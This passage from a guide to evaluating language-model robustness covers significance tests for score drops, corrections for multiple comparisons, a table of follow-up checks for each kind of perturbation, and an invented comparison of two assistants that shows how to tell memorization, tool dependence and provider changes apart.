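For smaller sets, the evaluator can use the exact test from *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which counts only the questions whose result changed. If the system hasn't really got worse, each of these is equally likely to be newly failed or newly solved, like a coin landing heads or tails. In the calculator test, 40 questions were newly failed and 16 newly solved. A fair coin tossed 56 times would land heads at least 40 times in about one of every thousand tries.

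Kübler and colleagues also recommend leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, since they cost money to run and add no evidence of a loss. They cut one benchmark nearly in half this way while keeping most of the questions whose results changed. But the shorter test exaggerates the size of the loss. A net loss of 24 questions is 6% of 400 but 12% of 200, so the shorter test can detect a loss but not measure its size.

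Testing many domains produces false alarms. Ten domains and three perturbations give 30 comparisons, and with 95% intervals one or two will seem to show a change when nothing has changed. *evalci* includes a reanalysis of nine models on a general-knowledge benchmark, in which three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for all 36 possible pairs. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compares very polite with very rude prompts for three models in six domains and reports uncorrected intervals, on the grounds that the comparisons were few and chosen in advance. About one of those 18 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so a single positive result means little. A simple correction for ten comparisons is to use 99.5% intervals.

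In the retrieval example, suppose each domain has 200 questions. The system newly fails 84 retrieval questions and newly solves 4, so the loss is 40 points, with a 99.5% interval of about 29 to 51. In reasoning, it newly fails 10 and newly solves 10, so the loss is zero, with an interval from a 6-point gain to a 6-point loss. The evaluator can conclude that retrieval fell sharply and that any loss in reasoning was probably small.

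Lassiter and Bent list another useful pair of figures: the average success rate under perturbation and the share of tasks that a system solves under every perturbation. The second makes a collapse under one condition obvious. Like the share of problems solved in every wording, though, it needs to be compared with the share solved in every one of the same number of unaltered runs.

### From a drop to its cause

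Before looking for a cause, the evaluator should rerun the baseline on the same day, reread the newly failed answers, and check the logs to confirm that the perturbation took effect. If the drop remains, the table gives the next step.

| Test | What a drop suggests | Rival explanation | Follow-up that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, frozen model | The provider changed the product | The first session contained helpful context | Test a clean session with no delay, and run new problems alongside old ones |
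| Delay, taught system | The system lost the lesson | It still has the lesson but can't find it | Inspect the notes, then paste the right one into the prompt |
| Context removed | The system relied on the extra help | The cut removed the answer | Ask a person to answer from the shortened text |
| Retrieval off | The system doesn't know the facts itself | It knows them but declines to answer without a source | Count wrong and declined answers separately, then ask for a best guess |
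| Tools off | The tools did the work | The system's instructions assume that it has them | Rewrite the instructions using separate practice problems |
| Agent software changed | The model needs that software | The new software altered the question or answer format | Log the exact text of every call and match the formats |
| Rewording | The system relied on the original wording | The new version is unclear | Ask people who haven't seen the original to answer it |
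| New numbers | The system had memorized the answer | The arithmetic is harder | Supply a calculator in both conditions |
| Another domain | The system doesn't recognise that its skill applies | It lacks knowledge of the new subject | Test that knowledge alone, then give a hint |
| Noise | The system copes badly with damaged input | The noise destroyed necessary information | Test people at the same severity |
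| Irrelevant material | The system is easily distracted | The added text changed the right answer | Have people solve the new version |
| Missing information | The system didn't notice the gap | It noticed but answered anyway | Read its reasoning, or ask whether anything is missing |

The evaluator can also check whether different tests make the system fail the same questions. Suppose rewording 400 rate problems makes a system fail 40 that it had solved, and adding typing errors to the originals also makes it fail 40. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, they would share about four problems. If they actually share 30, one cause probably explains both. The system may have memorized those problems word for word, or it may barely be able to solve them in any form. The evaluator can distinguish these explanations by running the original problems again, because a system will usually repeat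 a memorized answer but will often fail a borderline problem on the second try.

A missing drop needs checking too, because another tool or a leaked memory may have made up for whatever the evaluator removed.

### Rewording, transfer and corruption compared

Reynolds puts rewording, transfer to another domain and corruption into one family, but they test different things.

| | Rewording | Transfer | Corruption |
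|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The words or layout | The subject, and often the cue that a method applies | The quality or completeness of the input |
| What stays the same | The task and the answer | The underlying method | The subject |
| Right response | The original answer | Whatever the method implies in the new setting | The original answer, or a request for missing information |
| Effect on people | None, if the evaluator chose well | Often large | Depends on severity |
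| Main weakness it reveals | Reliance on presentation | Failure to recognise a familiar problem | Poor perception, distraction or overconfidence |

The same drop can mean different things in different tests. Suppose a system loses ten points in each. If rewording doesn't lower people's scores, all ten points reflect a weakness in the system. If corrupted text lowers people's scores by eight points, the system's drop is only two points larger than theirs. In the transfer test, a ten-point drop means little until the evaluator knows how well the system performs each skill alone.

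It makes sense to run the rewording test first, because moving a problem into another subject always changes its wording. If a system loses 20 points when the pump problem is reworded, a 25-point loss on the ship story doesn't show that the new subject caused much trouble. If a system passes the rewording test but fails on the story, that is clearer evidence that the new subject caused the failure. Corruption is more independent, since a system can be good at recognising hidden sums and still misread a blurred page.

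The evaluator's choices partly determine which test looks hardest. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that most coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, and that sensitivity to reworded instructions varied widely. But the faults came at a fixed rate of 20%, and an agent can often retry a call that times out. ToolRobustBench, which damaged the content that tools returned, found much larger losses.

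The average loss over a family of tests depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. If a system loses 2 points on each of five rewordings and 37 on one transfer test, its average loss is about 8 points. With only one rewording and one transfer test, the average would be 19.5 points.

### Diagnosing two systems

Suppose a depot is choosing between two assistants, Alder and Birch. The scores below are invented. The private problems are new, unpublished and equally difficult. Except where noted in the table, both assistants had a calculator and the evaluator ran the test in the first two days.

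| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate problems | 80% | 80% |
| The same problems again | 81% | 79% |
| Published problems, reworded | 78% | 70% |
| Published problems, typing errors | 78% | 69% |
| Published problems, no calculator or code | 52% | 77% |
| The same, with adapted instructions | 71% | 78% |
| Private problems | 79% | 71% |
| Private problems, reworded | 78% | 70% |
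| Private problems, no calculator or code | 51% | 45% |
| Sum hidden in a new story | 43% | 66% |
| The same stories, with a hint | 74% | 67% |
| Published problems with a figure missing: system points out the gap | 75% | 18% |
| Published problems a week later | 80% | 68% |
| Published problems first given that day | 79% | 67% |
| Newly taught facts, tested at once in a new session | 0% | 90% |
| The same facts a week later | 0% | 62% |

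Alder's most obvious weakness is that it loses 28 points without a calculator. Adapted instructions recover 19 of them, so most of the loss came from instructions that assumed the tool was there. Alder also does badly on the stories until it gets a hint. It can evidently do the sum and interpret the stories, but it often fails to identify that a sum is needed. This is a serious problem if staff want it to catch errors in contractors' reports, though it matters little for plain rate problems that they type in. Alder has no lasting memory, so staff would have to supply a new pump's flow rate every time.

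Without its calculator, Birch loses only 3 points on the published problems but 26 on the private ones. This difference, its lower score on private problems and its sensitivity to rewording suggest that Birch had memorized some of the published problems and could answer them without calculating. Memorization would also explain the losses from typing errors, which disturb the familiar wording, and some of the failures when a figure is missing. The evaluator can check by counting how often Birch gives the published answer to an incomplete problem. Birch's score of 71% on the private problems is a better estimate of its ability than its 80% on the published ones. It does nearly as well on the stories as on the private problems, so it seems to recognise hidden sums easily.

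Birch's 12-point drop after a week has a different cause. Birch scored just as low on problems it first saw on the day of the retest, so the delay itself can't be responsible. If a local control model's score didn't change over the same week, Birch's provider has probably changed the product. That change might also explain why Birch lost some of the facts it was taught, for example if it made Birch's search of its stored notes worse. Pasting the right notes into the prompt would show whether Birch can still use them.

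Birch would score far higher than Alder on Reynolds's combined index. If both systems scored 0.9 on the other two components, and retention were zero for Alder and 0.7 for Birch, Alder would get 0.01 and Birch 0.83. But for a depot that mainly needs rate problems solved, Alder is the better choice on this evidence, because it did better on new problems and its score held for a week. A depot that needs an assistant to remember its pumps should test Birch again before deciding, since most of the results in the table may come from a version its provider has since replaced.
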